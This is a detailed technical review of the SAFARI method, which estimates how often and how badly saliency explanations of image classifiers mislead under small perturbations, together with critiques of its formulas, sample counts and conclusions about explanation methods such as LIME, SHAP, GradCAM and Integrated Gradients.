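# SAFARI and the robustness of saliency explanations

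## Saliency explanations and two ways they can mislead

A neural network that classifies images turns thousands of pixel values into a score for each possible label, but users can't tell from that calculation why one label scored highest. Explanation methods try to supply the reason. Many produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a number representing its contribution to the decision and is usually drawn as a heat map over the image. A doctor can use such a map to check whether a network relied on a skin lesion or on the ruler beside it. This check is unreliable if a change to the image too small to see can alter the map, or can change the decision without altering the map.

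*SAFARI* measures how often and how badly saliency explanations mislead. It gives each pairing of a network with an explanation method two scores. The first is based on the most misleading explanation that a search can find near a given image, and the second is the probability that a small random change to the image produces a misleading explanation. Wei Huang, Xingyu Zhao, Gaojie Jin and Xiaowei Huang, all affiliated with the University of Liverpool, posted the paper in August 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2023.

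### How the methods produce a map

Most of the methods that SAFARI tests use gradients or other internal values of the network. The gradient of a label's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies this rate by the pixel's own value, so a pixel with value zero gets an attribution of zero however sensitive the network is to it. Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness. Once a network is confident, its score may barely respond to further small changes, and the gradient falls towards zero even at pixels that settled the decision. The method therefore starts from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, moves in a straight line to the actual image x, and averages the gradients on the way:

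g(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x dt

GradCAM uses the gradients that flow into the network's last convolutional layer. That layer contains a coarse grid of detected features instead of pixels, so GradCAM highlights regions rather than fine detail. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays constant. DeepLift refines LRP by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and distributing the difference.

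LIME and SHAP need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the image into segments, runs the network on many altered copies, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of that model form the saliency map. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds segments to a baseline one at a time, in varying orders, and assigns each segment the average change in output that adding it causes.

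### The norm ball and the two failures

SAFARI tests robustness around one image at a time, called the seed x. The norm ball B(x, r) contains every image within distance r of the seed. Under the maximum norm, for instance, these are the images in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in the seed by more than r. SAFARI uses a radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this lets each pixel change by up to three per cent of its range.

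Whether a perturbed image x′ keeps its label depends on the prediction loss J. Let y be the label that the network gives the seed, and f_i(x′) the score of label i on the perturbed image. Then

J = max over i ≠ y of (f_i(x′) − f_y(x′))

which is the lead of the best rival label over the original one. If "dog" scores 0.6 and "wolf" 0.3, J is −0.3 and the label holds; at 0.4 against 0.5, J is +0.1 and x′ is an adversarial example. The benchmark is the network's own verdict on the seed, right or wrong. Huang and colleagues call the scores probabilities, which would confine J to the range from −1 to 1, but they report values as high as 51, so their figures evidently use the raw scores that precede conversion into probabilities.

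A second quantity, the discrepancy D, measures how far the map of x′ differs from the map of the seed. Two thresholds divide its range: below α the maps count as consistent, above β as inconsistent, and in between the method leaves the matter undecided. The two failures are then

F̂ = {D > β and J < 0}: same label, different explanation

F̃ = {D < α and J ≥ 0}: different label, same explanation

Earlier work on attacks studied both problems. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced F̂ in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* with a medical example. A network classifies a pathology image as malignant, and the map highlights one patch of tissue, which the doctor decides to biopsy. A second image looks identical and is also classified as malignant, but the map highlights a different patch, so the doctor would take the biopsy there instead. To produce such pairs, they changed the image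 in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the maps. They then kept the image whose map had changed most among those that retained the original label. The attack worked on simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift.

F̃ comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018). For example, a scan's label might change from malignant to benign while the heat map still highlights the tumour, so a doctor who glances at the map sees nothing wrong. An ordinary adversarial example tends to produce a visibly odd map, and some researchers had hoped to detect attacks this way. Zhang and colleagues defeated this method by minimising two losses at once, one for reaching the wrong label and one for matching a map the attacker chooses. They attribute the weakness partly to the map accounting for only part of what the network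 does, which lets an attacker manipulate the two separately.

One can dispute whether either failure is a failure of the explanation. A network may rely on the same patch of tissue but draw the opposite conclusion from it, in which case an unchanged map is accurate. F̃ is dangerous mainly to someone who takes a normal-looking map as a sign that the label is correct.

The case against F̂ is more recent. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that two images can look alike and receive the same label without being alike to the network. The condition J < 0 requires only that the original label keep the highest score. Its lead may shrink to almost nothing, and a changed map may then correctly reflect a change in the network's calculation. The paper proposes comparing only images for which the predicted label's raw score stays within a set distance δ of its original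 value. Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure and an older sensitivity measure on well-trained and badly trained networks. The older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one, whereas theirs ranked the methods in the same order on both. This gives their measure some support, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, and two images can get the same score from different pixels.

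The objection matters when the aim is to rank explanation methods, because the network may be responsible for a poor score. It matters much less when the aim is to test a finished system's network and explanation method together, as SAFARI sets out to do. The objection also doesn't account for every case. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports two nearly identical photographs that a network labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but whose saliency maps differed remarkably.

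### Measuring the difference between two maps

For D the authors considered three standard measures of image similarity. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a common measure of how alike two pictures are in structure. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) asks whether the pixels that are high in one map are also high in the other. For maps a and b with means ā and b̄,

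PCC = Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(b_i − b̄)²)

They chose PCC and set D = 1/PCC, so that a weaker correlation gives a larger discrepancy. In the appendix, they ran their searches with each measure on three seeds and compared the resulting maps by eye. PCC followed the visible difference best, and its scale stayed the same across seeds and datasets. MSE also tracked the difference, but its values varied greatly with the seed and the image size. SSIM did worst. Three seeds judged by eye are thin evidence for a choice on which the paper's comparisons of explanation methods and training schemes depend, but a four-pixel example shows the problem with MSE. If the seed's map is (4, 3, 2, 1), doubling every value to (8, 6, 4, 2) leaves the pattern unchanged and PCC at 1, but gives an MSE of 7.5. Reversing the map to (1, 2, 3, 4) makes the most important pixel the least important, yet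 gives an MSE of only 5.

The thresholds are PCC above 0.6 for consistent maps (α = 1/0.6, about 1.67) and PCC below 0.4 for inconsistent ones (β = 1/0.4 = 2.5). They come from a rule of thumb in Akoglu's *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (2018), written for medical readers. Akoglu warns that researchers give the same strength of correlation different names. Users of SAFARI may set α and β more or less strictly to suit their application.

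The reciprocal creates a more serious problem. PCC runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means pixels high in one map are low in the other. Huang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1 and describe D as never negative, which implies that they take the absolute value, although their formula doesn't include one. The table compares three maps with the seed's map (4, 3, 2, 1) with and without the absolute value, and with the thresholds applied directly to PCC.

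| Map after perturbation | PCC | D = 1/PCC, with its sign | D from the absolute value of PCC | Thresholds on PCC itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.25: consistent | 1.25: consistent | consistent |
| (3, 1, 4, 2) | 0 | infinite in the limit: inconsistent | infinite in the limit: inconsistent | inconsistent |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | −1 | −1: consistent | 1: consistent | inconsistent |

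The reversed map counts as consistent whether D is signed or taken as an absolute value. The signed reading is worse because it counts every map with a negative correlation as consistent. Suppose the only highlighted pixel moves from one end of the map to the other, from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1). The PCC is −1/3 and the signed D is −3, so a clear case of F̂ would go unrecorded. With the absolute value, D is 3, which is above β, and the only negatively correlated maps still counted as consistent are those whose PCC with the original is close to −1.

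Under either reading, maximising D pushes the correlation towards zero but not beyond it towards −1. The published worst-case scores are consistent with this, since some are as low as a few millionths and none is negative. They are reliable evidence that a perturbation can destroy the resemblance between two maps, but they can't establish whether a perturbation could reverse the pattern. Defining D as 1 − PCC would fix this, giving 0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for a reversal. Applying the thresholds directly to PCC would also work, as the paper does when it writes F̂ as PCC < 0.4 together with J < 0.

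### Earlier measures and the gaps SAFARI addresses

Two older measures are the natural comparison. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola adapted the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change. Their score is the largest ratio, over all x′ in the ball, of the change in the map to the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) drops the denominator. Its measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map anywhere in the ball, and it cannot exceed r times the Lipschitz score. A small but abrupt change in the map right next to the seed raises the Lipschitz score sharply but barely affects max-sensitivity.

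Yeh and colleagues also point out that a method can score perfectly on any such measure without explaining anything. One that returned the same map for every image would have a sensitivity of zero. So they pair sensitivity with infidelity, the average squared error in using the map to predict how the network's output responds to larger changes in the input. SAFARI has no such test, but its second type of failure, F̃, offers some protection. A method that always returned the same map would never produce F̂, but it would turn every adversarial example into a case of F̃.

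Huang and colleagues name three gaps in this earlier work. One is that the measures are too narrow. They record the worst case and leave out how common bad cases are, so a network whose map goes wrong for half the ball can score the same as one whose map goes wrong for a billionth of it. They also concentrate on changes that preserve the label, and so miss F̃. (That restriction lies in the intention more than in the mathematics, since neither formula above contains a condition on the label.)

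The attacks by Ghorbani and by Zhang also don't suit every explanation method, because they follow the gradient of the map. When the map is itself a gradient, this requires second derivatives of the network. Those derivatives are zero in networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose graph consists of two straight lines, so both teams had to substitute a smooth approximation. LIME and SHAP provide no convenient gradient at all. SAFARI is therefore a black-box test that uses only the inputs and outputs of the network and the explanation method.

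The SAFARI paper overstates its novelty when it says that this makes it possible to evaluate the robustness of perturbation-based methods "for the first time", because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already measured the robustness of LIME and SHAP in 2018, also without gradients. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier ones, not the simple random sampling that the SAFARI paper ascribes to them. For LIME and SHAP, the new elements are the estimate of how probable a failure is and the whole of F̃.

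The last gap is that failures can be rare. A black-box test has no gradient to guide it to a failure, and random perturbations may almost never hit one. In one comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimated probability of F̂ was about one in 200,000, and that of F̃ was far lower. But in the same comparison, F̂ had a probability of about 45 per cent on CIFAR-10, where plain random sampling needed no more samples than SAFARI's own estimator.

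## How SAFARI searches for failures and estimates their probability

SAFARI computes its worst-case score with a genetic algorithm and its probability score with subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. Both are established algorithms that Huang and colleagues adapted to attribution maps.

### The search for the worst map

For F̂, where the label holds but the map changes, the worst case is the solution of

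maximise D(g(x), g(x′)) over x′ in B(x, r), subject to J < 0

For F̃, where the label changes but the map doesn't, SAFARI looks for the smallest discrepancy among adversarial examples:

minimise D(g(x), g(x′)) over x′ in B(x, r), subject to J ≥ 0

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. SAFARI starts with 1,000 random perturbations of the seed and computes a fitness value for each. It then picks parents at random, favoring fitter images, and each pair swaps a random half of their pixel values to produce two children. Mutation randomly alters some of the children's pixels but keeps the images inside the norm ball. Parents and children together supply the next generation. Huang and colleagues run the search for 500 generations, although it could stop once the best fitness levels off. In their test on one image from CelebA, a collection of celebrity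 photographs, the correlation between the maps settled after about 300 generations, and populations above 500 brought little improvement.

The fitness function has to both reward a misleading map and enforce the condition on the label. For F̂ it is I_c · D, where D is the discrepancy and I_c is 1 if the perturbed image keeps the seed's label and −1 if it doesn't. Among images that keep the label, fitness rises with the discrepancy. Images that lose the label get a negative value, so they rank below those that keep it.

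F̃ needs an extra stage because a random starting population will usually contain no adversarial examples. At first the fitness is J, which favours images that are close to changing label. Once more than half the population are adversarial examples, the fitness becomes −I_c/D. This equals PCC for an adversarial example and −PCC for any other image, so the population moves towards images whose label has changed but whose map still resembles the original.

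The selection rule doesn't fit these functions as the paper prints them. An image's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness:

p_i = F_i / Σ F_j

This gives valid probabilities only if no fitness is negative, but SAFARI uses negative values to mark images that break the constraint. Three images with fitness 2, 1.5 and −1.2 would have "probabilities" of 0.87, 0.65 and −0.52. The problem is worse in the first stage for F̃. If no image has changed its label yet, every J is negative, the minus signs cancel, and the image furthest from a change of label gets the highest probability. For example, values of −1 and −3 give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

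Huang and colleagues cite *Roulette-wheel selection via stochastic acceptance* (Lipowski and Lipowska, 2011) for the rule, and the procedure in that paper would avoid part of the problem. It draws an image at random and accepts it with a probability equal to its fitness divided by the highest fitness in the population. If at least one image has positive fitness, the procedure never accepts one with negative fitness, which is what SAFARI needs. But if every J is negative, all the ratios are at least 1, so the procedure accepts every image it draws and selection has no effect.

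The published searches do find adversarial examples, so the software presumably transforms the fitness values in a way the paper doesn't describe. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to choose a transformation, and the choice affects the search. For example, an image with fitness 4 is twice as likely to become a parent as one with fitness 2, but adding 1 to both values reduces the ratio to five to three. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of proportional selection.

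To test the search, Huang and colleagues compared it with simple Monte Carlo, which draws independent random perturbations. Each method had 500,000 samples, and the results are averages over 100 seeds. For this comparison they measured discrepancy by MSE and also recorded the two older measures, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz score.

| Dataset | MSE: genetic / random | Max-sensitivity: genetic / random | Lipschitz score: genetic / random |
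|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.549 / 0.271 | 36.1 / 15.2 | 13.7 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.436 / 0.589 | 328.1 / 38.5 | 314.9 / 40.2 |
| CelebA | 3.204 / 0.013 | 192.2 / 11.3 | 65.6 / 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10 the genetic algorithm found an MSE 72 times as large as random sampling did. It also did better on the two older measures, although its fitness function didn't reward them. Random sampling does so badly because most of the small changes in a random perturbation cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If some quantity depends equally on all of them, moving every number by the full radius in the right direction changes that quantity 96 times as much as a typical random perturbation does.

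The comparison shows that directed search beats undirected sampling, which is a weak baseline. It includes neither the Bayesian optimisation that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used nor a gradient attack such as Ghorbani's, so it can't establish how close the genetic algorithm comes to the true worst case. Part of the 72-fold difference may also come from MSE's sensitivity to scale. A search of this kind can show that a map barely correlated with the original exists, but it can't rule one out, because a better search might still find it.

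### From rare failures to a chain of common ones

The second score, with F standing for either F̂ or F̃, is

P_F(x) = ∫ 1[x′ ∈ F] q(x′) dx′, over x′ in B(x, r)

The bracket equals 1 if x′ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and q is the distribution of the perturbations. Huang and colleagues take q to be uniform, so P_F is the fraction of the norm ball's volume made up of failures.

Simple Monte Carlo estimates this share by counting, but for a small probability P_F and N samples, its relative error is about 1/√(P_F · N). Reducing the error to ten per cent therefore takes around 100/P_F samples, or ten million when P_F is one in 100,000.

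Subset simulation replaces the rare event with a series of more common ones. Engineers developed it to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, as Zuev explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), though *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called importance splitting. The method surrounds the failure region F with a nested series of larger regions, F = F_m ⊂ … ⊂ F_2 ⊂ F_1, where F_1 contains every image in the ball. Then

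P_F = P(F_1) · P(F_2 | F_1) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1))

In the paper's example, P(F_1) is 1 and the five conditional probabilities are each 0.1, so the product is 10⁻⁵. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 reasonably well.

For F̂, each successive nested region contains images with larger values of I_c · D, up to the threshold β. For F̃, the search has two stages, as in the genetic search. The threshold on J first increases in steps from negative values to zero, where the label changes. Among the resulting adversarial examples, the threshold on PCC then increases in steps to 0.6.

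The algorithm sets these thresholds as it runs. Suppose it starts with 1,000 random images. It ranks them by I_c · D and places the first threshold so that the top 100 pass, a share the paper calls ρ and sets at 0.1. It then copies these 100 until there are 1,000 images again. It spreads the copies out by moving each one through a random walk of 250 steps with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. Each step proposes a nearby image and moves there only if the new image is within the norm ball and its I_c · D is above the current threshold. The walks should leave 1,000 images spread evenly over the smaller region, and the algorithm sets the next threshold from these.

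In general, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also includes the ratio of the new image's probability under q to the old image's. The paper's appendix inverts this ratio, which would make the walk favour less probable images. The error doesn't affect the published results, because the ratio is always 1 under a uniform distribution, but the formula would need to be corrected before using another distribution.

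The chain ends when the threshold reaches the level that defines a failure, or when the estimate falls below ln P = −100 (P ≈ 10⁻⁴³). A reported value of −100 therefore means the algorithm stopped before it reached a failure.

### How many samples it saves

Huang and colleagues list how many samples each method needs to reach the same relative error, averaged over ten seeds. The fourth and sixth columns below follow from their stated settings but don't appear in the paper. The other columns come from their table.

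| Case | ln P | Samples listed for subset simulation | Evaluations with 250 steps per walk | Samples for simple Monte Carlo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, F̂ | −12.25 | 15,000 | 3.1 million | 1.13 × 10⁷ | 3.6 |
| MNIST, F̃ | −24.63 | 27,500 | 6.3 million | 1.34 × 10¹² | 210,000 |
| CIFAR-10, F̂ | −0.79 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, F̃ | −33.54 | 40,000 | 9.4 million | 7.22 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁸ |
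| CelebA, F̂ | −31.43 | 35,000 | 8.1 million | 9.29 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| CelebA, F̃ | −70.71 | 80,000 | 19.4 million | 4.68 × 10³¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The 15,000 samples listed for F̂ on MNIST count six levels of 2,500 images but omit the steps of the random walks, each of which requires a new map and a new set of label scores. The first level needs no walk, but each of the other five takes 2,500 walks of 250 steps, or 625,000 evaluations. The total is about 3.1 million evaluations, so the gain over simple Monte Carlo is between three and four times, not the 750 times implied by the listed figures. Dropping the steps would invalidate the listed error, because the error formula assumes walks long enough to make the samples independent.

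A later test supports the higher count. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran subset simulation with SAFARI's settings to estimate how often random perturbations change the label of an MNIST image. They counted 447,160 queries per image, even though the average probability was about 0.4 per cent, far higher than one in 200,000.

With 2,500 images per level and 250 steps, simple Monte Carlo takes less computation than subset simulation for an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Subset simulation becomes more efficient at around one in 100,000. For much rarer events the correction makes little difference, because no one could draw 10³¹ random samples anyway. The paper's figures for simple Monte Carlo are calculated rather than obtained by sampling.

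### How accurate the estimates are

Huang and colleagues checked subset simulation against 100 million random samples on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with Gradient×Input as the explanation method. Averaged over ten runs, the two sets of estimates nearly matched. Huang and colleagues describe the random samples as accurate down to a ln P of about −17 or −18. That is generous, because 100 million samples should contain only about four failures at −17 and one or two at −18. Four of the six probabilities in the table are even smaller, so they are not supported by a direct count of failures.

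The sensitivity tests are a reason for caution about those four. Longer walks made the estimates much more accurate, and rarer events needed longer walks. SAFARI set the walk length at 250 steps using events common enough to check the estimate against a count, then used the same length for events many orders of magnitude rarer. If walks are too short, many images stay close to the survivor they were copied from, so 2,500 images may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. According to the appendix, this problem is worse for high-dimensional inputs such as images, because the algorithm rejects more of the proposed moves.

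Statistical error alone would matter little for a probability as small as 10⁻³¹. For F̃ on CelebA, the paper's formula gives a relative error of 33 per cent. Its upper bound, which applies if errors at successive levels reinforce one another, is about 180 per cent. A greater risk is that the thresholds lead the samples away from certain failures. If some failures lie among images with ordinary maps, an early threshold may discard all the samples near them, making the estimate too low. Wang and colleagues also warn that a hand-made score works poorly when the failures form separate regions.

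In their own MNIST test, however, subset simulation overestimated the probability. It gave an average of 0.0096, against 0.0040 from a million random samples per image, and they blame intermediate thresholds that were too loose. The test concerned misclassification, not explanations, and served as the baseline for a rival method. There was also little need for subset simulation, because at a probability of 0.4 per cent, an estimate from 447,160 random samples would typically be within about two per cent of the right answer. On SAFARI's logarithmic scale, overestimating by a factor of 2.4 raises ln P by only 0.9, which is too little to affect a comparison between −20 and −70 but enough to reverse a close ranking.

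### Running time

The running time of both algorithms depends heavily on the explanation method. On an Nvidia A100 processor, computing and comparing 1,000 maps for CelebA took 0.06 seconds with Gradient×Input, 0.28 with Integrated Gradients, 693 with SHAP and 740 with LIME. A genetic search of 500 generations therefore takes about half a minute per image with Gradient×Input and about 4.3 days with LIME. A user who wants both F̂ and F̃ has to run the search twice.

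Subset simulation can take even longer. With 1,000 images per level, each level after the first requires 250 rounds of maps, which take about 51 hours for LIME. The paper reports a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ for F̃ with LIME on CelebA. At the stated settings and timings, that estimate would take about 36 days, so the experiments probably used lighter settings or a lot of parallel hardware. *Bayesian subset simulation* rules out the standard algorithm when each evaluation takes a lot of computation. SAFARI is therefore practical with LIME and SHAP for a handful of images, but hardly for a test set of thousands.

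### Later uses of the same techniques

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, used a genetic algorithm to find the fewest word changes that alter a LIME explanation of a text. Computational demands limited them to ten candidates and ten generations, and even then the search took about 250 per cent more time than a greedy search that changes words one at a time. The genetic search succeeded more often than the greedy one under some measures of similarity and less often under others.

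For images, *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) avoids the long search. Its black-box test blends important pixels from an image of the runner-up class into the original in a single step, which changed explanations more than random noise did. The test can quickly show that an explanation is fragile, but it doesn't estimate the worst case or the probability of failure.

Wang and colleagues have since applied rare-event estimation to language models. They replace the hand-made score in subset simulation with one learned from examples of failure, and use it to estimate how often users would get a model to produce unsafe text. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28 per cent.

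Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a close relative of subset simulation on a model's internal activations to estimate how often random input makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice. They could check estimates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ against a direct count from about four billion random inputs, a check SAFARI lacks for its smallest probabilities. Their method was less biased than the strongest earlier one, but its errors varied more from one fragment to the next, and some estimates were far too low. They traced the worst of these to a poor statistical model of the activations, which longer random walks would not have fixed.

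## What the experiments found about explanation methods and training

Huang and colleagues used the two scores to rank explanation methods and to compare ways of training a network. Most of the networks are small. These are LeNet5 for MNIST (99.1 per cent test accuracy), ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 (87.8 per cent) and MobileNetV1 for CelebA (91.7 per cent). Most results are averages over 100 seeds. One experiment uses a much larger network, Wide ResNet-50-2, on 20 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes.

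The radius of the norm ball depends on how far apart images of different classes lie in each dataset. It is 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA. The MNIST radius is 0.3 in the main text but 0.1 in the appendix, and the paper doesn't give a radius for ImageNet. A larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the true worst case can only stay the same or get worse as the radius increases.

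Some averages also differ between experiments. For F̂ on CIFAR-10 (same label, different explanation), ln P averages −0.79 in the sampling comparison and −18.63 in the comparison of training methods. These values correspond to probabilities of 45 per cent and one in 120 million. Averages over ten and 100 seeds can differ by chance, but a gap this large suggests that the experiments used different explanation methods or settings, which the paper doesn't specify. Comparing figures within one experiment is safer.

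Even there, averaging logarithms can obscure the most vulnerable images. If 90 images have a ln P of −100 and ten have a ln P of −1, the average is about −90, yet a random perturbation of a randomly chosen image would mislead nearly 4 per cent of the time.

### No method does best against both failures

On MNIST, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients were the most robust to F̂. Gradient×Input did badly, as did Guided Backpropagation, which passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. Against F̃ (different label, same explanation), the five methods tested performed about equally, though LRP did slightly better.

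Huang and colleagues then tested four explanation methods on four CIFAR-10 architectures. Integrated Gradients had the best worst-case score and the lowest probability for F̂ on all four architectures. The researchers attribute this to the way it averages gradients, which smooths out abrupt changes. But its average worst-case PCC never exceeded 0.13, so a search could still find a map almost unrelated to the original.

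The lead didn't carry over to ImageNet. The table compares the ImageNet results with those for ResNet20, one of the four CIFAR-10 networks. A higher PCC is better for F̂ and worse for F̃, and a lower ln P is better for both.

| Network and method | F̂: worst PCC | F̂: ln P | F̃: worst PCC | F̃: ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, Gradient×Input | 0.017 | −20.3 | 0.856 | −80.7 |
| ResNet20, Integrated Gradients | 0.038 | −45.1 | 0.831 | −87.6 |
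| ResNet20, GradCAM | 0.004 | −35.9 | 0.808 | −68.3 |
| ResNet20, DeepLift | 0.021 | −21.2 | 0.855 | −81.8 |
| ImageNet, Gradient×Input | 0.159 | −4.6 | 0.463 | −100 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | −39.2 | 0.515 | −100 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.233 | −98.7 | 0.944 | −76.7 |
| ImageNet, FullGrad | 0.315 | −100 | 0.799 | −75.7 |
| ImageNet, Extremal Perturbations | 0.126 | −4.3 | 0.957 | −32.6 |

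FullGrad, which combines gradient maps from several layers, had the best F̂ scores on ImageNet, followed by GradCAM. Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the region of the image that most strongly activates a given output, did worst on both failures. The comparison used only 20 images and gave no measure of spread, so small differences mean little, but the gap between −39 and −99 is large.

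Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients were the most robust against F̃ on ImageNet, although both trailed GradCAM and FullGrad on F̂. One reason to expect this trade-off is that a map that changes easily is likely to change while the label holds, which produces F̂, but also likely to change when the label does, which prevents F̃. The trade-off was extreme for GradCAM on DLA, another of the CIFAR-10 networks. GradCAM was the least robust of the four methods against F̂, with a failure probability of about 1.3 per cent, and by far the most robust against F̃. The most similar maps that the search found for adversarial examples had an average PCC of 0.21, against about 0.8 for the other methods.

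The worst-case score and the probability can also rank methods differently. On ResNet20, GradCAM had the lowest worst-case PCC for F̂, which makes it the least robust by that score. But its ln P of −35.9 corresponds to a probability about six million times smaller than Gradient×Input's, so its severe failures occupy only a tiny part of the norm ball. In this case the probability is more useful for ranking, because a map with a PCC of 0.004 and one with a PCC of 0.017 are both unrelated to the original.

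All these rankings depend on comparing maps pixel by pixel. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that such comparisons exaggerate fragility because they treat a highlight that moves by one pixel as lost. When they attacked Integrated Gradients on MNIST, only about 40 per cent of the most important pixels were the same before and after the attack. When they also counted pixels next to an important pixel in the other map, the overlap rose above 90 per cent. In their survey using flower photographs, 70 per cent of responses fitted a tolerant measure like this better than the strict one.

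They didn't test PCC, but it has the same weakness. If the only bright pixel in a map moves to the next position, PCC falls as far as if the pixel had crossed the whole image. This puts methods with fine-grained maps at a disadvantage and may explain part of the lead GradCAM has on ImageNet, since its maps are coarser.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP did very badly on F̂, with a worst-case PCC below 0.002 on all three smaller datasets. For LIME with 200 altered copies per explanation, ln P on MNIST was −0.37, so about 69 per cent of random perturbations changed the explanation, even without an attacker.

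Huang and colleagues' conclusion that using more copies doesn't significantly improve robustness holds for MNIST but not for CelebA. When the number of copies increased from 50 to 500, the probability for LIME rose from 63 to 73 per cent on MNIST but fell from 31 to 0.4 per cent on CelebA, a substantial improvement.

Huang and colleagues also examined how LIME divides an image into segments. By default, the quickshift algorithm groups similar neighbouring pixels into about 40 segments, and LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. A perturbation can therefore alter the map by moving the boundaries, even if the network's response to the image doesn't change. To test for this, they compared the usual procedure, which segments each perturbed image afresh, with one that reuses the seed's segments.

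| Dataset | F̂: worst PCC, new / reused segments | F̂: ln P, new / reused | F̃: ln P, new / reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00007 / 0.363 | −0.37 / −34.2 | −14.6 / −17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 / 0.0004 | −3.78 / −100 | −30.3 / −41.3 |
| CelebA | 0.00001 / 0.355 | −4.06 / −100 | −41.4 / −38.7 |

Reusing the segments almost eliminated random cases of F̂. The effect was largest on MNIST, probably because most of each image is plain black, and in those areas quickshift has little except noise to base its segments on. Reusing the segments barely reduced F̃ on MNIST and made it slightly more likely on CelebA.

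The table suggests that the explanation methods are responsible for the lack of robustness, but SAFARI attributes it to the geometry of the network, specifically the high curvature of its loss, "but not the XAI methods". The network was the same in both halves of the test, so its curvature can't explain why the probability on MNIST fell from 69 per cent to about one in 10¹⁵. The segmentation step, which is part of the explanation method, caused nearly all the random failures. The ImageNet results also count against the claim, since ln P for F̂ ranged from −4 to −100 on a single network.

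The worst-case results give their view more support. On CIFAR-10, the search found a map with a PCC of 0.0004 even with the segments fixed. On MNIST and CelebA, the worst-case PCC rose to about 0.36, still just below the 0.4 threshold for failure. Something other than segmentation must be causing these failures, and the network is an obvious candidate.

LIME's own randomness could also explain some of the measured change. LIME chooses its altered copies of an image at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different maps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations become inconsistent when there are fewer copies than segments, but they report no test that repeats LIME on the unperturbed seed. Such a test would show how much the maps change without any perturbation.

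Randomness is unlikely to explain the worst cases at 200 copies. If randomness alone pushed PCC below 0.4 even once in a million runs, random perturbations would fail at least about that often, and ln P would be no lower than about −14. The estimates with reused segments are −34 and −100. Randomness could matter much more at 50 copies, because LIME then estimates around 40 coefficients from only 50 data points. This may be why the CelebA result improved so much with 500 copies.

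### Why training might help

If curvature causes some of the failures, a network with less of it should have more stable explanations. Huang and colleagues support this idea with a short proof, which they call Proposition 1. It concerns explanations that are simply the gradient of a loss ℓ, so g(x) = ∇ℓ(x). Suppose that this gradient changes at a limited rate K throughout the norm ball:

‖∇ℓ(x′) − ∇ℓ(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖

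The explanation can then change by at most K·r within the ball. To find how much the loss can change, follow a straight line from x to x′. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most K·t·r. Adding up these differences over a path of length at most r gives ½Kr², so

|ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖·r + ½Kr²

A smaller K therefore lowers the limit on both changes. The SAFARI paper estimates K from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes around a point. A strict limit would need the largest Hessian anywhere in the ball, not just the one at the seed. In ReLU networks, the gradient can also jump, and then no finite K exists.

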